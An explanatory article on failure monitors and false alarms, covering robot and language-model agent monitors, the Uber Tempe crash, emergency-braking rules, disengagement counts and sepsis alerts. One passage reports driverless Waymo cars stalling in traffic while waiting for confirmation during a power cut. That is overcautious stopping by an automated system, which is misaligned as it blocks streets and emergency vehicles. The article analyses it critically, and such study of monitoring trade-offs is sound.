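The researchers had set each monitor's threshold so that 5% of the successful attempts in one set would trigger an alarm, and then measured the false alarm rate on other attempts. The rate was 7.25% for the monitor in the example and 26.5%, averaged over three runs, for a monitor that reads the controller's internal signals. The second monitor added about 0.5 resets to the cost of each task. It was good at ranking failures above successes, but because of distribution shift, a threshold chosen on some tasks did not carry over to tasks held out from calibration. A designer who used the intended 5% in the cost calculation would have underestimated the number of false alarms for this monitor by a factor of about five.

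A third monitor, which compares several movements the controller proposes for the same moment, had a false alarm rate of only 2.3%, but using it still raised the estimated cost. An ideal detector could have that rate without raising the cost, but this monitor missed some failures and detected others late.

The researchers then chose thresholds to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5%. In five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on the test attempts, so the monitor was effectively switched off. A rule that gave up at step 168, regardless of what the robot was doing, nearly broke even because successful attempts with this controller typically took 97 steps.

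The monitors were more useful when failures were common. With the weakened controllers, the monitor that reads internal signals saved resets in three of six tests. The largest saving, 0.043 resets per task, came in a test where 34% of attempts failed. When more attempts fail, more alarms save time and fewer interrupt attempts that would have succeeded.

### Gentler responses to the same alarm

When the researchers replaced the reset with the recovery movement and kept the alarms the same, the excess cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. If the robot goes on to succeed, a false alarm now adds only the 20 or 30 steps of the movement, which is equivalent to about 0.02 to 0.03 resets instead of 1.24. Even so, none of the monitors in the main tests showed a clear saving over never intervening.

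A designer can also combine several fallbacks. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a robot that tries four in turn when it finds no safe action. It brakes, then backs up to the last position where it had a safe action, then searches for a new plan with more options, and finally asks a person to take over by remote control. The paper treats how often the robot uses each fallback as a main result, to be reported next to the collision rate.

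When alarms are often wrong, a gentler response is better, provided that the response still works when an alarm is right. Slowing a car down causes little delay and protects against the consequences of many misread signs, but slowing down does not help a drone that is about to land on a road.

### When a miss can cause severe harm

The figures from *RESCUE* apply to failures that only waste time. All 262 failures in the experiments were attempts that ran out of time in a simulator, so none could cause injury or expensive damage. The researchers also chose the costs themselves instead of measuring them in a factory or a home.

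The formula extends easily to harmful failures. Suppose that each failure without an alarm also does damage worth *M* resets on average, and that an alarm prevents it. Then *M* joins the time saved by a justified alarm. It also makes a false alarm more expensive, because the new attempt may itself fail and do damage:

break-even rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *d* × (*c* × (*T* − *t*) + *M*) / (Δ + *C* + [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *M*)

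With the other values unchanged, the limit rises quickly:

| Average damage per missed failure, in resets | Break-even false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.6 | 7.2% |
| 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 82% |

Even with its false alarm rate of 7.25%, the monitor is justified if failures cause damage worth an average of 0.6 resets each. One failure in 100 that breaks something worth 60 resets is enough to reach that average. The unfavourable result for this monitor is therefore weak evidence about robots that handle glass or work beside people.

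This argument for tolerating false alarms holds only under two conditions. The alarm has to come before the damage, but in these experiments it came at step 133 on average, long after a robot might have dropped something. The fallback also has to be safe. If an unnecessary stop can injure someone, as it can in traffic, that harm belongs in Δ and pushes the limit back down. High false alarm rates also make the robot less useful. At 50%, only 43% of attempts would succeed instead of 86%, and the owner might prefer to do without the robot.

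### Accurate alarms that make software agents worse

Software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, show the same gap between predicting a failure and preventing it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether an agent would fail. The model predicted failures well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

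On questions that require facts from several documents, undoing actions reduced the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%. Another, GLM-4.7, stayed at 70%. The alarm helps the agent in some tasks it would have failed and derails it in others where it would have succeeded. It does more good than harm only if

failure rate > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate)

The recovery rate is the share of failing tasks that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate is the share of succeeding tasks that it spoils. The intervention raises overall success only if the agent's failure rate exceeds the disruption rate divided by the sum of the two rates. In a trial with 50 simulated household tasks, the intervention rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes, so the threshold was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the rule predicted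 a small benefit. In the full test of 202 tasks, success rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with the warnings. At the same recovery and disruption rates, an agent that usually succeeds would have lost far more successes than it gained.

Vasudev and colleagues estimated that even a perfect predictor would raise success on the document questions by only 4 to 8 percentage points. Nearly all the harm on those questions came from alarms in the first two steps, which led the agent to abandon a correct answer it already had. The researchers therefore recommend testing such a monitor on 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention, before deploying it. They tested only simple interventions, and more targeted ones might disrupt less.

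An alarm can be unnecessary even when the agent has made an error. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. A monitor that flagged every error and nothing else would have perfect precision as usually measured, but about half of its alarms would interrupt an agent that would have recovered on its own.

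At the other extreme, some tasks cannot be saved. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed simulated household tasks from the same moment, either continuing, handing over to an expert or giving up. Among the moments with a predicted failure risk above 70%, handing over was best in 46% and giving up in 48%. No threshold on the predicted risk could separate the two groups, and making the predicted probabilities more accurate did not help.

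Zhang and colleagues then trained a controller on the results of the responses instead of on failures alone. In 300 new tasks, this controller handed over 35% to a stronger language model, and 45% of the tasks succeeded. A controller that reacted to predicted failure handed over 48%, and 37% succeeded. The advantage was small in two sets of reasoning problems, where the only help available was the same model checking its own answer.

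For programming agents, the easiest response is to start again, but that helps only if the failure was due to bad luck. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found that predictors of failure mostly detect difficult problems and weak models. A score based only on how many other models had failed a problem reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, compared with about 0.62 for predictors based on the agent's work. Such predictors therefore tend to flag the attempts that a second try is least likely to fix.

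A better fallback can still make such alarms worthwhile. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped programming agents when a monitor predicted failure, with a threshold meant to interrupt no more than 25% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch raised the share of solved problems from 66.6% to 66.8%. With the same alarms, the share rose to 71.8% when the new attempt was given the old attempt's code changes to use or ignore. With a stricter target of 5% and no second attempt, the monitor reduced computation, measured in tokens, by between 14.6% and 20.4%, but it also stopped some attempts that would have succeeded.

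## How have false alarms been handled on public roads?

On a public road, missed hazards and false alarms can both injure people outside the vehicle. A car that fails to brake may hit a pedestrian, and the driver behind may run into a car that brakes for no reason.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo SUV, and an Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a television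 show on her phone.

The board also reconstructed what Uber's software did. The sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the SUV was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
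| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; the software detects an emergency and holds back the brakes |
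| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; an alert sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

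### The one-second delay

The software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision would require decelerating at more than 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but received no warning when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay out of concern that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

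If the hazard was still there after one second, the SUV braked as hard as the limits allowed, if that could prevent the collision. If that could not prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the SUV gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

Concern about false alarms can explain the delay, but it is a poor reason for the weak response afterwards, because a hazard that has persisted for a second is less likely to be a false detection than one that has just appeared. Yet Uber's design used its gentlest braking only when the hazard had persisted and a collision had become unavoidable.

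The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what the delay cost. When the software detected the emergency, the SUV was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at 70 km/h. It hit the woman at 63 km/h. These are the approximate impact speeds under other settings, if she had still been in the way:

| Change to the software | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| None | 63 km/h |
| No limit on how fast braking builds up, but the same delay | 60 km/h |
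| No delay, but the same limit on how fast braking builds up | 50 to 55 km/h |
| Neither the delay nor that limit | 28 km/h |

Removing only one of the two precautions would have made a modest difference. The 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the emergency mattered more. Uber later simulated the crash with new software that kept each object's position history and allowed for people crossing anywhere. In the simulation, the SUV started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision.

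The NTSB accepted that briefly delaying a manoeuvre may be reasonable in an experimental system that is expected to make errors. It objected to combining the delay with the decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and concluded that this decision had increased the risk of testing on public roads. It also found that Uber relied too heavily on the operator. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked whether operators were paying attention.

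Uber had also switched off the SUV's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Uber's radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the factory braking switched on, assuming ideal sensors. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. The SUV avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to move out of its path, and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

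After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. It also allowed braking to build up four times as fast and introduced hard braking to make unavoidable crashes less severe. The company reported no increase in false alarms. But it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 40 km/h at the time, so this is weak evidence about what would have happened at the 72 km/h allowed in Tempe.

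### Braking for no reason

Uber had some reason to worry about sudden braking. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test vehicles were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking.

Ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking have the same problem, often called phantom braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, investigates it as a possible defect. In February 2022 it opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. That month it also began investigating about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints. Manufacturers have also recalled cars for this reason.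 In October 2021, for example, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a software update had caused false collision warnings and emergency braking.

There was about one complaint for every 1,200 Teslas and one for every 6,100 Hondas. These are not false alarm rates, because many drivers never complain, others complain after several incidents, and nobody records how many harmless situations each car passed through without braking. Complaints can justify investigating a problem, but they are not enough to tell whether one manufacturer has set its threshold better than another.

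ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, gives engineers a method for dealing with such cases before a car goes on sale. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software fault. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by the design's limits when nothing is broken. For example, a car may brake because its radar, working normally, picks up a strong reflection from a metal plate.

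Under this standard, engineers must assess unintended braking as a hazard, alongside the failure to brake. They consider how badly it could injure someone and whether the people involved, including a driver behind, could control the situation. They then look for conditions that might trigger it, change the design where the risk is too high, and test the result in known situations while searching for unknown ones. Because they assess the whole event, lowering the false alarm rate is only one possible remedy. Weaker or shorter braking may also give the driver behind enough time to react, but it offers less protection when the hazard is real.

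### How FMVSS 127 tests both errors

In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which will make automatic emergency braking compulsory on new cars and light trucks. The text in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* includes tests for both missed hazards and false activation. These are the main ones:

| Situation | Speed of the tested car | Requirement |
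|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle ahead | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | No contact |
| Vehicle ahead moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | No contact |
| Vehicle ahead braking, at a distance of 12–40 m | 50 or 80 km/h | No contact |
| Pedestrian emerging from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | No contact |
| Pedestrian standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | No contact |
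| Pedestrian walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | No contact |
| Steel plate lying on the road | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of unnecessary braking |
| Gap between two parked cars | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of unnecessary braking |

The plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick, like those that cover holes during roadworks. In the other false activation test, the car drives between two stationary vehicles whose nearest front wheels are 4.5 metres apart. Testers run both tests with and without the driver braking, and the limit applies only to deceleration beyond what the driver's braking would produce. A car can therefore pass even if it brakes for the plate at just under 0.25 g, which would slow it by almost 9 km/h every second.

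The standard tests for missed hazards much more thoroughly than for false alarms. Testers can choose any speed within the ranges for the detection tests, but they check false activation in only two situations, at one speed and in daylight. All the tests take place on a dry track with clean sensors, and none involves driving under a bridge or an overhead sign. NHTSA acknowledges in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that the two false activation tests are not comprehensive. The agency chose them because it believes they are the most common situations of this kind and because existing systems are known to have difficulty with them.

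In effect, the standard limits misses but leaves the false alarm rate on the road up to the manufacturer. Drivers also have little choice. Carmakers asked for permission to fit a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off, but they may do so only in police vehicles.

### What the carmakers objected to

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, joined Toyota and Volkswagen in asking NHTSA to reconsider. They argued that a car that must never touch the obstacle has to brake earlier, when it is less certain that a collision is coming:

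- The Alliance calculated that in one test with a hidden pedestrian, the car must respond within 0.35 seconds. A human driver behind could not react that fast, so a false alarm could cause a rear-end collision.
- Toyota pointed out that a system can learn to allow for bends and parked cars but cannot predict what the driver ahead intends to do.
- Volkswagen argued that pedestrians often change direction to avoid a collision themselves, so early braking would sometimes be unnecessary.

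Toyota and Volkswagen wanted the standard to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. The petitioners also wanted to let a car pass each test if it succeeded in, for example, 5 of 7 attempts. If a car avoids contact in 95% of runs, and the runs are independent, it has only a 36% chance of passing all 20 tests when each is a single run, but about a 93% chance when each requires 5 successes in 7 runs. To have a 95% chance of passing all 20 single-run tests, it would need to avoid contact in 99.7% of runs. A manufacturer can reach that rate with better sensors, or by making the existing system more sensitive and accepting more false alarms.

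NHTSA refused both requests in November 2024. It called the objections largely speculative because no petitioner had produced data showing that false alarms would become more frequent. It had no such data either, so its own analysis assumed that the false-alarm rate would stay the same as in existing cars. It added that the rule's estimated benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs, so extra rear-end crashes were unlikely to outweigh the benefits.

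That ratio is a good argument for requiring emergency braking, but the carmakers were asking for a somewhat looser requirement. Their request should be judged by comparing the extra injuries that the stricter, no-contact version prevents with the extra false alarms it might cause. NHTSA estimated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would lead to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 moderate ones, 3 serious ones and 1 death a year, at a cost of $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the benefit of emergency braking for pedestrians. The stricter version also prevents some injuries in collisions between vehicles, but the agency could not estimate these precisely. A modest rise in rear-end crashes could therefore cancel the advantage of the no-contact requirement, even if the rule as a whole remained well worth having. Neither side had measured whether such a rise would occur.

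The Alliance also complained that it would be unfair to demand more sensitive systems and then order recalls when those systems braked for nothing. It compared the situation to early airbags, which injured some passengers because the standard of the time required them to inflate with great force. NHTSA rejected the comparison because the standard directly caused the airbags' force, whereas nothing in FMVSS 127 requires a car to brake for an obstacle that isn't there. The agency argued that false alarms occur in too many circumstances for a fixed test to cover, so case-by-case defect investigations suit them better. That approach is reasonable for rare and unforeseen triggers, but a recall comes only after drivers have experienced the problem.

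### The rule in late 2026

The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court suspended the case the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule, and that the case was still suspended in April 2026.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to give large manufacturers two more years, until 1 September 2031, to meet its automatic emergency braking mandate, and small manufacturers until September 2032. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, explained in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In early tests, cars from the 2025 model year could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. Two years earlier, the agency had been more optimistic, citing tests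 at 70 km/h in which the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle on every run rose from 10% to 56% in a single model year.

The extension is still a proposal, so the 2029 deadline remains in force until the agency adopts a final rule. The agency has also asked the public for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. Such data could settle the 2024 argument if manufacturers report how far their cars drove and how often they braked unnecessarily.

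### Driverless cars that wait for an answer

A driverless taxi has no one at the wheel to take over, so it may stop and ask a remote employee for help. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of Waymo's cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

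Waymo gave its own explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 such lights on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes sends a person a request to confirm its choice first, and so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

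An invented example shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose staff can answer 300 requests an hour for a fleet of 1,000 cars. On a normal day the cars send 100 requests an hour, so nobody waits long. In a power cut, each moving car meets a dark traffic light every five minutes and requests confirmation at one in ten of these lights, which makes 1,200 requests an hour at first. After 20 minutes, about 250 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait about 50 minutes for an answer. If the cars sent requests at only one light in 40, the staff could keep up.

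A power cut affects the whole fleet at the same time, just as one shadow can affect many successive camera images. A designer who assumed that cars ask for help independently would therefore have overestimated how well the normal capacity could cope. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the company treats each car as a separate case.

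Some of the stops were more justified than others. A brief pause at a dark traffic light is justified, since human drivers should stop there too. The confirmation requests may have been mostly unnecessary, but Waymo did not disclose how many there were or how often a person overruled the car, so nobody outside the company can calculate their precision. The long waits in traffic lanes were a badly executed fallback, because a car stopped in the middle of a junction blocks others and is at risk. Waymo later suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups. That was justified, because the city had asked people to stay off the streets and emergency vehicles needed room.

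Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for firefighters and police. The information about power cuts is a better remedy than raising the threshold for requests, because dark traffic lights are to be expected during a power cut. But it does not help the car judge whether another driver will give way, and Waymo gave no figures on whether fewer requests would mean more mistakes.

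Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, block roads and disrupt the mobile network at once, so the cars might need a safe response that does not depend on a remote employee.

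Despite these problems, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, covered more than 270 million driverless miles up to that June. The comparison includes some of the harm from unnecessary braking, because it counts crashes in which a car is hit from behind, whoever is at fault. It leaves out delayed passengers, blocked streets and any harm caused by holding up an ambulance. It also doesn't show how much of the safety comes from caution. A car that asked for help less often might be just as safe, but only a comparison of different settings could establish that.

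### Why disengagement counts mislead

For years the best-known public statistics on automated driving came from California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing automated vehicles to report their disengagements every year. Companies had to report a disengagement if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Journalists often divided the distance driven by the number of disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

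The small numbers alone make such rankings unreliable. In the reports for 2019, Baidu had 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles and Waymo had 110 in about 1.45 million. Baidu therefore ranked higher, with about 18,000 miles per disengagement compared with Waymo's 13,000. But with only 6 events, a 95% confidence interval for Baidu runs from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles, so the figures do not show which company was better. The companies also drove on different roads and judged for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety.

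A disengagement is a fallback, so a count of disengagements combines justified alarms with false ones and leaves out misses. This is the main problem with the count, and a larger sample would not solve it. If a system never handed over control and its driver never intervened, it would record no disengagements before a crash. A simple count also gives equal weight to the two disengagements on the Tempe SUV's last journey. In the first, about 19 minutes before the crash, the operator took control three seconds after the system gave a warning. In the second, she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

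Ranking companies this way could also discourage cautious handovers. Suppose a test driver meets 40 doubtful situations in 10,000 miles, and each has a 2.5% chance of ending in a collision if nobody intervenes. A driver who always takes over will have 40 disengagements and no collisions, while one who never does will have no disengagements and, on average, one collision. A company that wants a good ranking has a reason to prefer the second driver, or at least to tell its drivers to wait until they are sure. According to the NTSB, Uber expected its operators in Arizona to intervene only when a collision was imminent, though the board did not link this to disengagement statistics in its findings.

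The reports also covered only testing, so they left out the commercial services that now do most of the driverless driving. The stops in San Francisco would not have appeared in them. A car's request for confirmation would not count as a disengagement anyway, because the car stays in automated mode.

Regulators have since turned to other measures. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and these reports directly record the consequences of misses. In April 2025 the California DMV proposed replacing the annual disengagement report with reports on system failures, hard braking and vehicles that become stuck on the road. Reports of stuck vehicles would cover stops like those in the power cut. Counts of hard braking share some of the weakness of disengagement counts, because they treat braking for a child the same as braking for a shadow.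 A company could improve its figures by braking less in both cases.

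## How do people respond to frequent false alarms?

Some safety systems act on their own alarms, as automatic emergency braking does in a car. When the fallback is a human decision, an alarm prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. People who have seen many false alarms may respond late or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Hospital staff more often speak of alarm fatigue, in which too many alarms of any kind dull people's responses. Even justified alarms add to it, because each one takes time and attention.

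In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it or switching it off). They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse and observed that designers often choose an alarm threshold without considering how rare the hazard is.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguished two responses to an alarm system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means getting on with other work while it is silent. Ideally, compliance would depend only on the alarm's precision, and reliance only on how often hazards occur while the alarm is silent. False alarms would then reduce only compliance, and misses would reduce only reliance.

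Dixon, Wickens and McCarley studied this question with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; published in a journal in 2007). The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. For example, a student might have to work out whether the gauge's value was within 800 of 5,500, and press a key if it was not. Each student completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, half of which included a failure.

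One group had no help, and a second had an aid that announced every failure correctly. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One of these aids raised 32 false alarms but never missed a failure, while the other missed 32 of the 40 failures but raised no false alarms. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
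|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a justified alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d*′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The students with the false alarms did worse than those with no aid. They still accepted 93% of the justified alarms, but only after a delay, which suggests that they checked the gauge first. Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid was prone to misses responded quickly to every alarm.

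The false alarms also made students rely less on that aid's silence, although the aid never missed a failure. Before any alarm sounded, the students should have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the target. But their average tracking error was 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none. Students with the aid that missed failures averaged 182, and the difference from 243 could be due to chance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more readily than misses, and so come to distrust the whole aid. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) reports eye tracking from simulated drone flights, in which frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

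The gauge experiment had about eight students per group, nothing serious at stake and false alarms in 80% of harmless trials, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect in real workplaces. However, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler found the same main pattern in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, where false alarms affected reliance while misses left compliance unchanged. In another experiment, with aids that were right 55% to 100% of the time, misses reduced compliance too, but only slightly.

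### When people tolerate false alarms

Air traffic controllers receive an alert when two aircraft may come too close. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and others examined 495 of these alerts from five US control centres, and about 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored the true ones or answered them later. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert. Controllers can see both aircraft on their screens, and they know that a missed conflict could kill hundreds of people. Either fact could explain why they kept paying attention, but the records don't show how much each one mattered.

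People's responses also depend on whether they can see what set off the alarm. In a driving simulator, collision warnings with no apparent cause reduced drivers' trust in the system and their compliance with it. Unnecessary warnings that drivers could connect with something on the road increased both. A driver may think such a warning is overcautious but still conclude that the system works.

The effort of checking an alarm may also matter. In earlier drone simulations, the gauges had red and green zones that a pilot could read at a glance, and false alarms had less obvious effects on the pilots' other tasks. But Dixon and colleagues point out that those experiments measured the other tasks too coarsely to rule out harm.

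Tolerating false alarms is often the right decision. If checking an alarm takes one minute and ignoring a real hazard does harm equivalent to losing 1,000 minutes, then under the cost rule for thresholds, any alarm with more than about a 0.1% chance of being justified is worth checking. People don't reliably follow that rule. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and others, about nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. Someone who did this with a monitor that had 10% precision would ignore nine alarms in ten, however harmful a miss might be.

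### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics improve a patient's chances, but the first signs are easy to confuse with other illnesses. Many US hospitals therefore use software that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis from the health record and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a widely used model of this kind in 2018.

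*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested that first version on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The model calculated a score every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted 6 or more as an alert. The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Alarm precision was 12%, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have checked about eight patients for every case they found.

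Even these figures overstate how much the model helped, because doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught. Only 183 of the patients it identified had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays flagged. Epic had reported much better performance, partly because its developers dated the start of sepsis from the moment a doctor intervened. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the model had in effect learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

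Karin Molander, an emergency physician who chairs the charity Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that staff were turning off alerts from some sepsis programs without even acknowledging them. But staff at five Johns Hopkins hospitals usually responded to another learned monitor, TREWS, even though only about a quarter of the hospital stays it flagged between 2018 and 2020 involved sepsis. Clinicians recorded an assessment for 89% of flagged patients, and for 73% within three hours.

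Clinicians were less likely to respond promptly to an alert if there had been many in the previous 24 hours, which fits alarm fatigue. Among 2,463 patients with sepsis who received a long course of antibiotics and had a prompt assessment, clinicians looked at the alert but wrongly dismissed it in 712 cases (29%). They did so more often when typical symptoms were absent, which is when an alert could add most to their judgement.

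### Revised models and trials up to 2026

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested tuned copies on 227,091 visits in four US health systems. In each system, they chose a threshold that caught 60% of cases. Precision was between 13% and 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version at the same detection rate. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a threshold that suits one hospital may be far too high or too low for another.

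*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied the untuned second version in three Boston-area hospitals while its scores were hidden from staff. With each patient counted once, it caught 62% of cases and produced about six false alerts for every true one. With every prediction counted, and judged by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it produced 24 false alerts for every true one. The second count is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift. The new version is clearly better than the old one, but most of its alerts are still false.

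Trials of sepsis alerts have had mixed results:

- Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, describe a randomised study of 598 emergency patients in which a learned model also notified a pharmacist. The typical time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital.
- A randomised trial in Thailand, which *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) summarises, raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from about 60% to 68%.
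- A septic-shock alert made no difference to early treatment in another randomised study. The rates with and without it were 39.0% and 38.9%, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026).

The largest trial, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, used no machine learning. Researchers introduced a simple alert at 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, a few wards at a time and in random order. The alert uses three vital signs and misses many cases of sepsis. Even so, among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert after adjustment, and patients without sepsis benefited too. A nurse and a doctor assessed the patient after each alert, and staff also received training and feedback. The benefit probably came from extra attention to patients who were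 getting worse for any reason.

*Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) linked digital alerts to a statistically significant fall in deaths at only one of four hospital groups in England. Staff used alerts better where an emergency team was available day and night and where they did not have to divide their attention among several alert systems.

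### Warnings designed for people

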